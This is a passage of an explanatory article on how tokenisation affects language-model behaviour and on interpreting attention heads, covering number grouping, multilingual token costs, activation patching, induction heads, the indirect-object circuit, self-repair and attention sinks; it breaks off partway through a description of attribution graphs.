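Llama 3.1's tokeniser cuts numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left. It encodes 1000000 as 100/000/0 and 10000 as 100/00. The token "100" stands for 100 × 10,000 in the first number and 100 × 100 in the second. Grouping from the right, as people do with commas, gives 1/000/000 and 10/000, where each token represents a number of units, thousands or millions.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, such as 8492079913 + 4877278482. The model got 36.5 per cent right when the digits were grouped into tokens from the left, as normal (849/207/991/3 and 487/727/848/2), and 70.2 per cent right when they were grouped from the right (8/492/079/913 and 4/877/278/482). The weights and the visible text were the same in both runs.

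A person who saw only the first set of answers would conclude that the model was bad at arithmetic, when much of the error came from the encoding. Even with the digits regrouped, the model still failed on three questions in ten, and the experiment doesn't explain how it adds. Some tokenisers, such as StableLM 2's, avoid the issue by splitting numbers into single digits. It is unclear how large the effect is in the largest current models. They can work through a long sum in written reasoning or use a calculator, so the error is most likely when a small model has to answer at once.

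### Spelling and counting letters

A model receives each token as a number that contains no information about its letters. To count the letter r in "strawberry", it must have learned from its training text how the tokens in that word are spelt. Models do learn a good deal about spelling, and Zheng and colleagues cite earlier studies that recovered it from token embeddings. Models may learn it because related words often share no tokens. For example, GPT-2 encodes " dictionary" as one token and " dictionaries" as diction/aries. Knowing how each token is spelt gives a model a general way to connect such words.

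Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to count the most frequent letter in each of 1,001 words and word pieces. It was right 66.5 per cent of the time with normal tokens and 73.5 per cent when every character was its own token. The same change raised its score from 49.7 to 57.4 per cent on inventing phrases for acronyms, and from 68.6 to 82.9 per cent on choosing the right description of a piece of code. Tokens are only part of the reason for bad letter counting, since the model still miscounted more than a quarter of the time when it received each letter separately.

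The problem persists in 2026 models, at least when they answer without written reasoning. In the scan by Tang and colleagues, Qwen3.8 27B could repeat but not spell 6,822 tokens, or 2.7 per cent of its vocabulary. It could repeat and spell another 5,745 but miscounted their characters. These errors matter most in part numbers, usernames and code, where one wrong letter changes the meaning and a reader may not notice it.

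### Unequal cost and quality across languages

Languages that are rare in the tokeniser's training data get few entries in its vocabulary, so it splits their words into many small pieces. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, found that Qwen3 normally uses close to one token per character for nine languages, including Tamil, Bengali and Armenian.

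A language at one token per character would need about 4.5 times as many tokens as English does in OLMo 2's tokeniser, for a text of the same length. Providers usually charge by the token, so the bill would rise by the same factor. Replies would also take more steps and less text would fit in the context window, but a reader couldn't see any of this in the reply.

The effect on quality is harder to isolate. On a multiple-choice science test, Qwen3 8B averaged 78.3 per cent across 27 languages, but scored only 36.1 per cent in Tamil and 38.8 per cent in Malayalam, two of the languages it splits almost into single characters. A shortage of Tamil training text is more likely to be the main cause than the tokeniser, because Gemma 3 12B has much longer tokens for Tamil and still scored only 40.8 per cent, against an average of 82.7. The shortage would also explain why a tokeniser has few Tamil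 entries. Ghosh and Jyothi say that their study cannot separate these factors.

### How well models cope with unusual splits

Zheng and colleagues used 20 English benchmarks to test whether models fail completely on splits they never saw in training. For each prompt, they drew a random split from all splits finer than the canonical one, by repeatedly cutting tokens into smaller valid tokens. In a second condition, they split the whole prompt into characters. Ghosh and Jyothi ran similar tests in July 2026 with six tasks in 27 languages. The figures below are average drops relative to each model's score with canonical tokens.

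| Model | Languages | Random split | Split into characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | English | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27 | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Qwen2.5 kept 93.4 per cent of its performance on text encoded in a way not used in its training. Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies and lost about twice as much performance in the multilingual one as in the other. The tasks differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but Ghosh and Jyothi also found large differences between languages within their tests.

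Unusual splits make a prompt longer, which alone could explain the losses. Ghosh and Jyothi therefore repeated the science test with unusual splits that had almost the same number of tokens as the canonical ones. They conclude that most of the gap remained, but their figures are mixed. The Hungarian score fell from 78.9 to 71.1 per cent, while the English score went from 88.0 to 87.9 and the French score rose slightly.

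They also trained Qwen3 8B further on English questions, each encoded in up to 30 ways. Accuracy on random splits rose from 71.8 to 74.8 per cent across all languages. Accuracy on canonical splits rose as well, so the relative loss stayed at about 8.6 per cent and the model remained just as sensitive to how the text was split.

These results matter in practice because developers sometimes prune or replace a model's vocabulary after training, which gives the model splits it was not trained on. Ghosh and Jyothi note that unusual splits can also weaken the effect of safety training.

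All the models in the table are instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers trained them further on examples of requests and good replies. Base models, which are trained only to continue text, perform far worse. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models prompts split into characters, the models produced strings such as "Yoou" and "haviin". At most 32 per cent of the words in their output were on a list of 10,000 common English words.

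To find the reason, Zheng and colleagues trained a small Llama base model on requests and replies, then changed one part of the procedure at a time. After the normal procedure, 79 per cent of the words in the model's replies were on the list. When they removed the markers that separate the request from the reply, the figure fell to 7 per cent. When they kept the markers but replaced the requests with the first part of each reply, it was 18 per cent. The model apparently needs to learn that a reply is a separate turn, which doesn't have to continue the style of the request.

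Two smaller tests support this explanation. Asked to repeat a word that had an unusual split, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 90.8 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0 per cent, so both could identify the word. In the second test, the models had to pick the misspelt word from a pair in which the other word was spelt correctly but split unusually. They scored 48.2 and 55.8 per cent, close to guessing. Both models seem to process an unusual split as a misspelt word. The base model continues the apparent mistakes, but the tuned model answers in clean English, so its reply gives no sign of the problem.

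### How early layers put words back together

The word-repeating test suggests that models can assemble a word from unfamiliar pieces. Attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so the last token of a word is the first position where a model can combine all the pieces.

Zheng and colleagues cite two studies of this process, *Token erasure as a footprint of implicit vocabulary items in LLMs* (2024) and *From tokens to words* (2025). Both argue that a model combines sequences of tokens into the larger units of an implicit vocabulary, including sequences that the tokeniser would never produce. The first reports that, at the last token position of a word, information about the separate tokens fades in the early layers. One would expect this if a representation of the whole word replaces them.

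But the reassembly is incomplete. Ghosh and Jyothi took the final vector at the last token of a sentence and used it to search for the sentence's translation among candidates in another language. Random splits made the search less accurate in all three models, which would not happen if early layers fully rebuilt every word. Chinese, Japanese and Korean were generally affected less than other languages, and Thai was affected the most.

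Nobody can yet predict which splits a model will reassemble well. Tang and colleagues took tokens that models had failed on and replaced them with others that spell the same text. Undoing only the last merge fixed 38 to 44 per cent of the failures in three models. Splitting into characters fixed 48 to 54 per cent. A search that tried up to eight promising splits for each token and kept the best fixed 85 to 89 per cent. The search tests the model's answers, so it finds a good split but doesn't show why the others fail. The word-repeating test has a similar limit, because a correct answer doesn't show which layers or attention heads produced it.

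### What a text log loses

Many token sequences give the same text, so a saved string may not be enough to recover the tokens that the model produced. For example, number the nine-token vocabulary from the previous section from 1 to 9 in the order a, d, h, n, s, t, an, and, sand, and suppose that the model writes "s" followed by "and".

| Step | Token numbers | Text |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes its reply | 5, 8 | sand |
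| The log saves the reply | None | sand |
| An engineer encodes the saved text | 9 | sand |

The engineer believes the replay uses the same input, but the model now receives token 9, which has its own embedding. If token 9 is undertrained, the replay can show an error that didn't occur in the original conversation. If the original contained an undertrained token and the replay doesn't, the error disappears in the replay.

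Tang and colleagues give a real case in which only the token numbers differ. When a user asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, the model described a game about building forts. When the prompt said "fort awesome", it described a library of icons. Tang and colleagues then went back to "fortawesome" but encoded it as different tokens that spell the same string, and the model gave the relevant answer again. A text log of the two "fortawesome" prompts would show the same question with two different answers and no visible cause.

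A chat program that stores the conversation as text and encodes it again for each new message can give the model different tokens from those it generated in its earlier replies, even though the text is the same. This is most likely with long replies, since they often contain at least one non-canonical split, which is a split the tokeniser would not produce when encoding the same text.

Some information is lost before encoding. Certain tokens contain only part of a character's bytes, and a program that can't decode them may save a placeholder symbol instead. Other tokens never result from encoding any text. Land and Bartolo find these by decoding each token, encoding the result, and checking whether they get the original token number back. In Cohere's Command R models, more than 1,400 emoji tokens failed this check.

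Anyone who runs the weights can avoid this problem by saving the token IDs and the exact version of the tokeniser. If the tokeniser is public, an API customer who receives only token counts can encode the saved reply and compare the totals. In the example above, the provider would report two output tokens, but encoding the saved text would give one. Equal totals don't guarantee that the tokens match, because two different splits can have the same length.

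## What an attention head computes and what its weights show

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one token position to another. A model relies on them when it assembles a word from several tokens or uses a name from 2,000 tokens earlier. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve in each layer. Each head gives every available position an attention weight between 0 and 1, and anyone who runs the model can display these weights as shading over the words. The shading shows only part of what a head does, even though it looks like an explanation of the model's answer.

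### Queries, keys and values

The formula comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A head multiplies the residual-stream vector at each position by each of three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. In GPT-2 small, each of these is a vector of 64 numbers. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* describes the query as what a position seeks, the key as what it offers, and the value as the information it passes on. Q, K and V in the formula are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per position.

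QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two match well. Softmax, the formula that also turns next-token scores into probabilities, turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1. Models that generate text give positions after the current one a weight of zero.

Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, stops them from growing with d. In GPT-2 small √d is 8, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 would be 16, 8 and 0 without the division. Softmax would then give the first position more than 99.9 per cent of the weight, and training could hardly adjust the head.

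In a small example, a head with d = 4 processes the third token of a text. Its query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys at the three positions are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the weights in the table. The head then multiplies each position's value vector by its weight and adds the results. In this example, the value vectors have lengths 0.1, 2 and 1.

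| Position | Score | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.09 |

The first position gets two thirds of the attention and contributes the least. A display of the weights would highlight the wrong token.

### Where a head reads and what it moves

A fourth matrix, W_O, converts the head's result back to the size of the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, grouped the four matrices into two pairs. If xᵢ is the residual-stream vector that the head reads at position i, written as a row, then

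score(i, j) = xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ / √d

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) · xⱼ W_V W_O

The QK matrix, W_Q W_Kᵀ, determines which positions the head attends to, and the OV matrix, W_V W_O, determines what it moves from them. Reversing the sign of the OV matrix would reverse the sign of everything the head adds to the residual stream without changing its attention weights.

The OV part is much harder to read. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, trained an ordinary model with 125 million weights and examined how it continued "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Oskin translated the contributions of feed-forward units and attention heads into vocabulary scores. One feed-forward unit gave high scores to superlatives and another to negative words, but the attention heads gave high scores to unrelated tokens and ranked "worst" below 44,000th.

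Oskin then trained models whose values must lie between 0 and 1, with extra pressure for each entry to respond only to certain contexts. Between 44 and 62 per cent of the entries became selective detectors, such as detectors for plural nouns referring to people, and the models performed about as well as the ordinary model. The result is promising, but it comes from single training runs at a small scale, and the method doesn't help with reading the values of existing models.

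### The dispute over attention as explanation

Many papers before 2019 presented attention weights as the reasons for a model's answer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weights are faithful, meaning that they describe the computation that produced the output. Their main models were recurrent networks, not transformers. These networks processed each text word by word in both directions and had one attention layer on top. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and medical records.

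Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, attention's correlation with word deletion was about 0.3, and its correlation with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, was still only 0.37. In a much simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65.

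They also expected different weights to give a different answer. In one negative film review, the model gave most weight to "waste". Jain and Wallace kept everything else fixed and searched for weights as different as possible that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. They found a set that emphasised "was" and gave effectively the same output. Randomly shuffling this review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Diabetes was an exception, because changing the weights did change the prediction when a record contained clear evidence of the disease.

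A likely reason is that the network has already mixed information from the surrounding words into the vector at "was", so several positions can carry the same evidence. Transformers have the same problem after their first layer, because each residual-stream vector may contain information from any earlier token.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. An average film review has 179 tokens and the model outputs a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so finding a second possible explanation doesn't make the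 first one false.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. Giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score for diabetes from 0.775 to 0.706, but the score for one set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing the weights on the news task therefore reveals little about attention in general.

Next they trained whole models to match the original predictions while using very different attention weights. This worked, although the weights could not differ as much as those set by hand. To test whether the alternative weights were as informative as the originals, they gave both to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. The table shows that model's F1 scores.

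| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful, so they contain information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that alternative weights exist, and that researchers should hesitate before treating attention as the only correct account of a prediction. They concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the reader wants a plausible account or a faithful one.

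Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that both sides had left out the value vectors. They multiplied each weight by the length of its transformed value vector, as in the worked example. They applied this to BERT, a transformer from Google that reads text in both directions. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads put a lot of weight on the separator token at the end of each passage, and that changing this weight hardly affected the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's vectors tend to be short where its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Attention seems to go to the separator when the head has nothing to move, much like the attention sinks of later models.

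This correction takes little compute and is worth making, but a long contribution can still have little effect. Two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel out, and later layers may not use what a head adds, or may remove it.

The dispute has not been settled in theory. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both 2019 positions rest mainly on experiments. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that later formal arguments against attention as explanation are wrong. They isolate the part of the attention matrix that affects the output, call it efficient attention, and report that it has a causal role in tasks that require context.

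Researchers now treat attention weights as a source of hypotheses. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the dispute and conclude that only interventions can show which heads drive a behaviour. They cite a 2019 study in which heads that put large weights on neighbouring tokens were among the least important, while heads for rare words had lower average weights but were essential. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention methods, also warns against treating visible weights as a faithful causal explanation.

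### Ablation and activation patching

An intervention changes one part of the computation while the model runs and measures what happens to the output. Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether a certain head helps GPT-2 small complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Activation patching takes four steps:

1. Run the model on this prompt and record the scores of "Mary" and "John".
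2. Run it on a prompt with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Laura gave a drink to", and save the head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the head's output with the saved one. All later layers compute their results from the altered residual stream.
4. Compare the new scores with those from the first run.

If Mary's lead over John shrinks, the rest of the model was using information about the names from the head's output. If nothing changes, the head may be irrelevant here, even if it gave "Mary" a lot of weight.

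Ablation removes a head's contribution to test whether the model needs it. The simplest version sets the head's output to zero. This can disrupt the model for an irrelevant reason, because later layers may rely on the head's average output. Mean ablation therefore replaces the output with its average over many similar prompts. If a head's output indicates both that a name comes next and which name it is, averaging over prompts with different names keeps the first and removes the second. Resample ablation instead uses the head's output from an unrelated prompt.

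These methods measure the head's total effect, including its influence on later heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to measure the direct effect separately. Path patching substitutes the head's output only along chosen paths, such as those that reach the final scores without passing through another head.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are among the best-understood heads. They continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes them as part of a circuit of two heads in different layers. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the circuit raises the score of "sat" as follows:

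1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "sat" reads the token before it and adds information about "cat" to the residual stream at "sat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" produces a query that matches the key at "sat", because the vector there now contains the information that "cat" came before.
3. The OV part of the induction head copies "sat" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

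In a display of the weights, the second "cat" would attend to "sat", which a reader could easily mistake for a link between a subject and its verb. Researchers rule out this explanation by feeding the model a sequence of random tokens twice, since random tokens have no grammar for the head to use. They check whether the head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time, and whether it raises that token's score.

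Ablation confirms that models depend on these heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads to zero in models that had learned artificial token sequences from the prompt alone. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect, so the losses weren't just a result of damaging the model.

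It is less certain how much else induction heads do. The 2022 paper argues that they play a major role in in-context learning in general, meaning picking up any kind of pattern from the prompt, not just literal repetition. It also acknowledges that earlier work used the name loosely, for several behaviours that tended to occur together. Researchers are still studying how the heads form in training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that they take longer to emerge when the context is longer.

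### A circuit for choosing a name

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the indirect-object task, for which Wang and colleagues found a fuller circuit in GPT-2 small. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences. The average lead was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent. The lower figure probably reflects different prompts and stricter scoring.

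A model can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues started at the final scores and worked backwards with path patching, testing at each stage which earlier heads affected the ones they had already found. They identified 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class of head | Active at | Mainly reads from | Effect |
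|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | Records that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | Signals where the name occurred before |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
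| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | Varies | Raises "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The name movers give "Mary" an average weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy the names they attend to, Wang and colleagues applied each head's OV matrix to the vectors of many names. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. The two negative name movers attend to the same names but lower their scores. The two classes would look alike in a display of attention weights, although they have opposite effects on the right answer's score.

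Wang and colleagues also used patching to test whether the duplicate-token and induction heads pass on the repeated name itself or the position where it first occurred. They replaced these heads' outputs with ones from sentences where only the position signal differed, and then with ones from sentences where only the name differed. Changing the position signal did at least 88 per cent as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name did less than 8 per cent as much. So the heads mostly pass on a position, and the induction heads do a different job here from the copying they are known for.

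Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a weakness. It relies on detecting the repeated name, so repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that trial and error could also have found this failure, but the circuit gave them a reason to look for it.

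With every other head mean-ablated, the 26 heads kept 87 per cent of Mary's lead, which is strong evidence that they do most of the name selection. They do not fully explain the model's answer, because the experiments left the feed-forward parts in place without analysing them. The model could not do the task when all the feed-forward parts after the first layer were removed. Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, they found some important heads that attended to neither name, so even the next size up seems more complicated.

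### When other heads compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, Mary's lead fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup name movers made up for much of the loss. A researcher who relied on this ablation alone would have wrongly concluded that the name movers contribute little to the answer.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training, leads the model to develop backup components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed that dropout isn't necessary. They removed whole attention layers from a model with 7 billion weights trained without dropout, using factual prompts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less damage than its direct effect on the answer suggested, even though later layers also lost its input. In their examples,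 a later attention layer made up part of the loss by increasing its own contribution.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads on ordinary text and measured how much the rest of the model compensated, which they call self-repair. They calculated it as the difference between a head's direct effect on the correct token's score and the actual change in that score when the head was removed. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers, across several families of models. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

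Some of this compensation occurs because the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before computing the final scores. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks enough to scale everything up by 2 per cent. The new score is 1.02 × (10 − 0.5) = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other head has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

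Another part of the compensation comes from components that normally work against the head. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects and the score falls by only 0.3. The neuron has merely stopped subtracting, but it looks as if another component replaced the head. The two negative name movers behave this way, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the compensation for the missing name movers to them.

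Real substitution also occurs. Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the normal name movers read, and the backups began to move names. The backups also move names in some ordinary texts without any ablation. One hypothesis is that several heads can do the same job, and the first to do it leaves a signal that stops the others.

Components often oppose each other in newer models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream during normal runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if both contributions had the same length, the second would cancel about a fifth of the first. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.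 So although GPT-2 is convenient for finding circuits, it may not be representative.

Further interventions showed that a layer adjusts the strength of its correction depending on what the previous layer added. An ablation in these models would therefore also change the next layer's correction, so its result would combine the two effects.

Ablation is still useful despite compensation. Finding a circuit requires only a rough division into important and unimportant heads, and Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads matter so much more than the rest that partial compensation rarely hides them. Any misclassified heads are likely to be borderline ones. Induction heads seem to have no substitutes, which would fit the collapse of the smaller models that lost theirs, but the evidence is anecdotal. Researchers can also reduce the distortion by avoiding zero ablation, holding the final divisor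 fixed, and measuring direct effects as well as total ones.

Removing several heads together can expose substitutes, but there are too many combinations to test them all. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and the 26 heads of the name circuit alone have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues searched for subsets whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. They found no large differences when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. When they chose heads one at a time to maximise the difference, they found subsets whose removal made Mary's lead differ by up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model, almost as much as the original lead of 3.56. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes in ways they could not interpret.

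## What is still unexplained about attention

Ablation and patching can show that a head matters for an answer, but they are much less useful for explaining why the head attends to one position and not another. Heads often attend to the first token of the text, which may have nothing to do with the task. In other cases, where a head attends depends on features of the text that no display of attention weights can show. On long inputs, how well some models answer depends on where the important part is.

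### Attention sinks

In most language models, many attention heads give a large share of their weight to the first token, regardless of what that token is. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured the effect in GPT-2 small on 300 samples of ordinary text, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a sample gave the first position an average weight of 0.56, compared with about 0.03 if they had spread their attention evenly.

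Sinks got their name from an attempt to save memory, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts. A program can keep the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, but perplexity suddenly rises by orders of magnitude when the first few tokens drop out. Keeping just four initial tokens as well prevents this, although they carry almost no meaning.

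Ran-Milo and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 produces its sink. The model adds a learned constant vector b, the query bias, to every query a head computes. Each attention score therefore includes the term

b · (xⱼ W_K) / √d,

where xⱼ is the vector that the head reads at position j. This term is the same whichever token is doing the attending, so a large value at one position attracts attention from everywhere. The first position has by far the largest values. GPT-2's vector for position 1 passes through the first feed-forward part, which gives it three enormous entries out of 768. The key matrices of later layers turn these entries into a key that points in much the same direction as the query bias.

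To test this account, they changed one part of the model at a time:

| Change | Average weight on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Erase the embedding of the first token | 0.561 |
| Set the key weights for the three large entries to zero | 0.367 |
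| Set the key weights for three random entries to zero | 0.563 |

In GPT-2, the attention sink depends on the position signal, not on the word. Sinks can't depend on the same components in every model, because some models have them without a query bias, without feed-forward parts, or without any position encoding. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single circuit explains sinks in all architectures. A repair designed for one model may therefore do nothing in another, and a model trained without one of these components may form a sink through others. The explanation for GPT-2 is also incomplete, since removing the query bias leaves almost half of the sink's attention weight in place. It covers how the sink works but doesn't explain why training produces one.

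### Why models have sinks

The most popular explanation for attention sinks is that they let a head output almost nothing. Softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, so a head cannot give every position zero weight. If it has no useful information to move, it can put nearly all its weight on a position with a very short value vector, which makes its output close to zero. BERT's heads seem to do this with the separator token.

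Two papers published after the GPT-2 study look for a principle that holds across circuits. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* that, under conditions they checked in pretrained models, a head can output zero for some tokens if and only if those tokens attend to a sink. Earlier work had shown only that a sink is one way to switch a head off.

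Súkeník and colleagues examined a second explanation, that attention sinks protect the model from over-mixing. Attention averages vectors from different positions, which tends to make them more alike, and after many layers the tokens might become hard to distinguish. The researchers took heads from four models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared the extreme where each token attended only to itself with the one where it attended equally to itself and all earlier tokens. A head's value and output matrices could in theory cancel the mixing, but in most of the trained heads the vectors became more alike as attention spread out.

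Over-mixing is a risk, but a model can avoid it without a sink, because a token that attends only to itself doesn't mix with others either. Heads in which tokens do this are common. Súkeník and colleagues calculated that a sink can usually be built with smaller weights than self-attention of this kind. Training normally penalises large weights, which would explain why sinks are more common than these heads.

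On a third view, sinks are a by-product of the architecture. Sinks often occur at the same tokens as massive activations, a few extremely large numbers in the residual stream such as the three entries in GPT-2. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) changed how the model normalises its vectors, and the massive activations disappeared while the sinks remained. They could suppress either without making the model worse at predicting text. They attribute sinks mainly to the number of dimensions in each head and the lengths of the training texts.

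These explanations are compatible. Because of softmax, a head needs somewhere to put unused attention weight. A sink provides that place, and one result is less mixing. Sun and colleagues showed that a model can work without sinks, but their experiments don't establish whether it still needs some way of switching heads off.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) argues that sinks don't all do the same job, because the same stripe in an attention map can come from two different computations. In one, the sink's value vector is close to zero and the head is off. In the other, which the paper calls broadcast, the sink's value vector has normal length and the head adds much the same information to every token that reads it.

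Both kinds of sink have been found in DINOv2, a family of image models. Setting the value of an off-switch sink to zero made little difference, but giving it an ordinary value disrupted the model. For broadcast sinks, removing the value caused the disruption.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. In an image model, every position can attend to all the others, so a sink can collect information about the whole picture and pass it on. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same however the text continues. A head that attends to it can therefore add a constant but no information about the later words. A sink further into the text would not have this restriction.

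### Designing sinks out

In gated attention, the model uses the current token's vector to compute a gate, usually between 0 and 1, and multiplies an attention head's output by it. A gate near zero suppresses that output whatever the head's attention weights are. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, gating reduced the average weight on the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent and the largest activation from about 1,053 to 94. The gated model also scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of long-input tests, compared with 31.7 for the ungated model.

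Whether a gate removes attention sinks depends on its design. When all heads shared one gate, the first token still received 30.1 per cent of the attention. Sun and colleagues found that gates removed sinks only if they depended on the input. This is good evidence for the off-switch explanation, because a fixed gate can't turn a head on for some tokens and off for others.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, adds that gating makes training more stable and a model's numbers easier to store at low precision. But it says researchers understand little about how gating prevents sinks from forming during training and have no standard tests for comparing gates. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) has since proposed an explanation based on training gradients, using a model with 410 million weights.

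Removing a sink may also shift its function elsewhere. In Fesser and colleagues' image models, gating eliminated the off-switch sinks but increased the number of broadcast sinks. A gated model's attention maps look cleaner but are not necessarily easier to interpret, because a head can put all its weight on meaningful words and still contribute nothing if its gate is closed.

### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

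An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that led a model from a prompt to its next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the current form of the method at Anthropic. Its units are features, learned patterns of activation that often correspond to something a person can name, such as "first name". Building a graph takes four steps:

1. Train a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts. It is made of features, of which only around a hundred are active at any one token.
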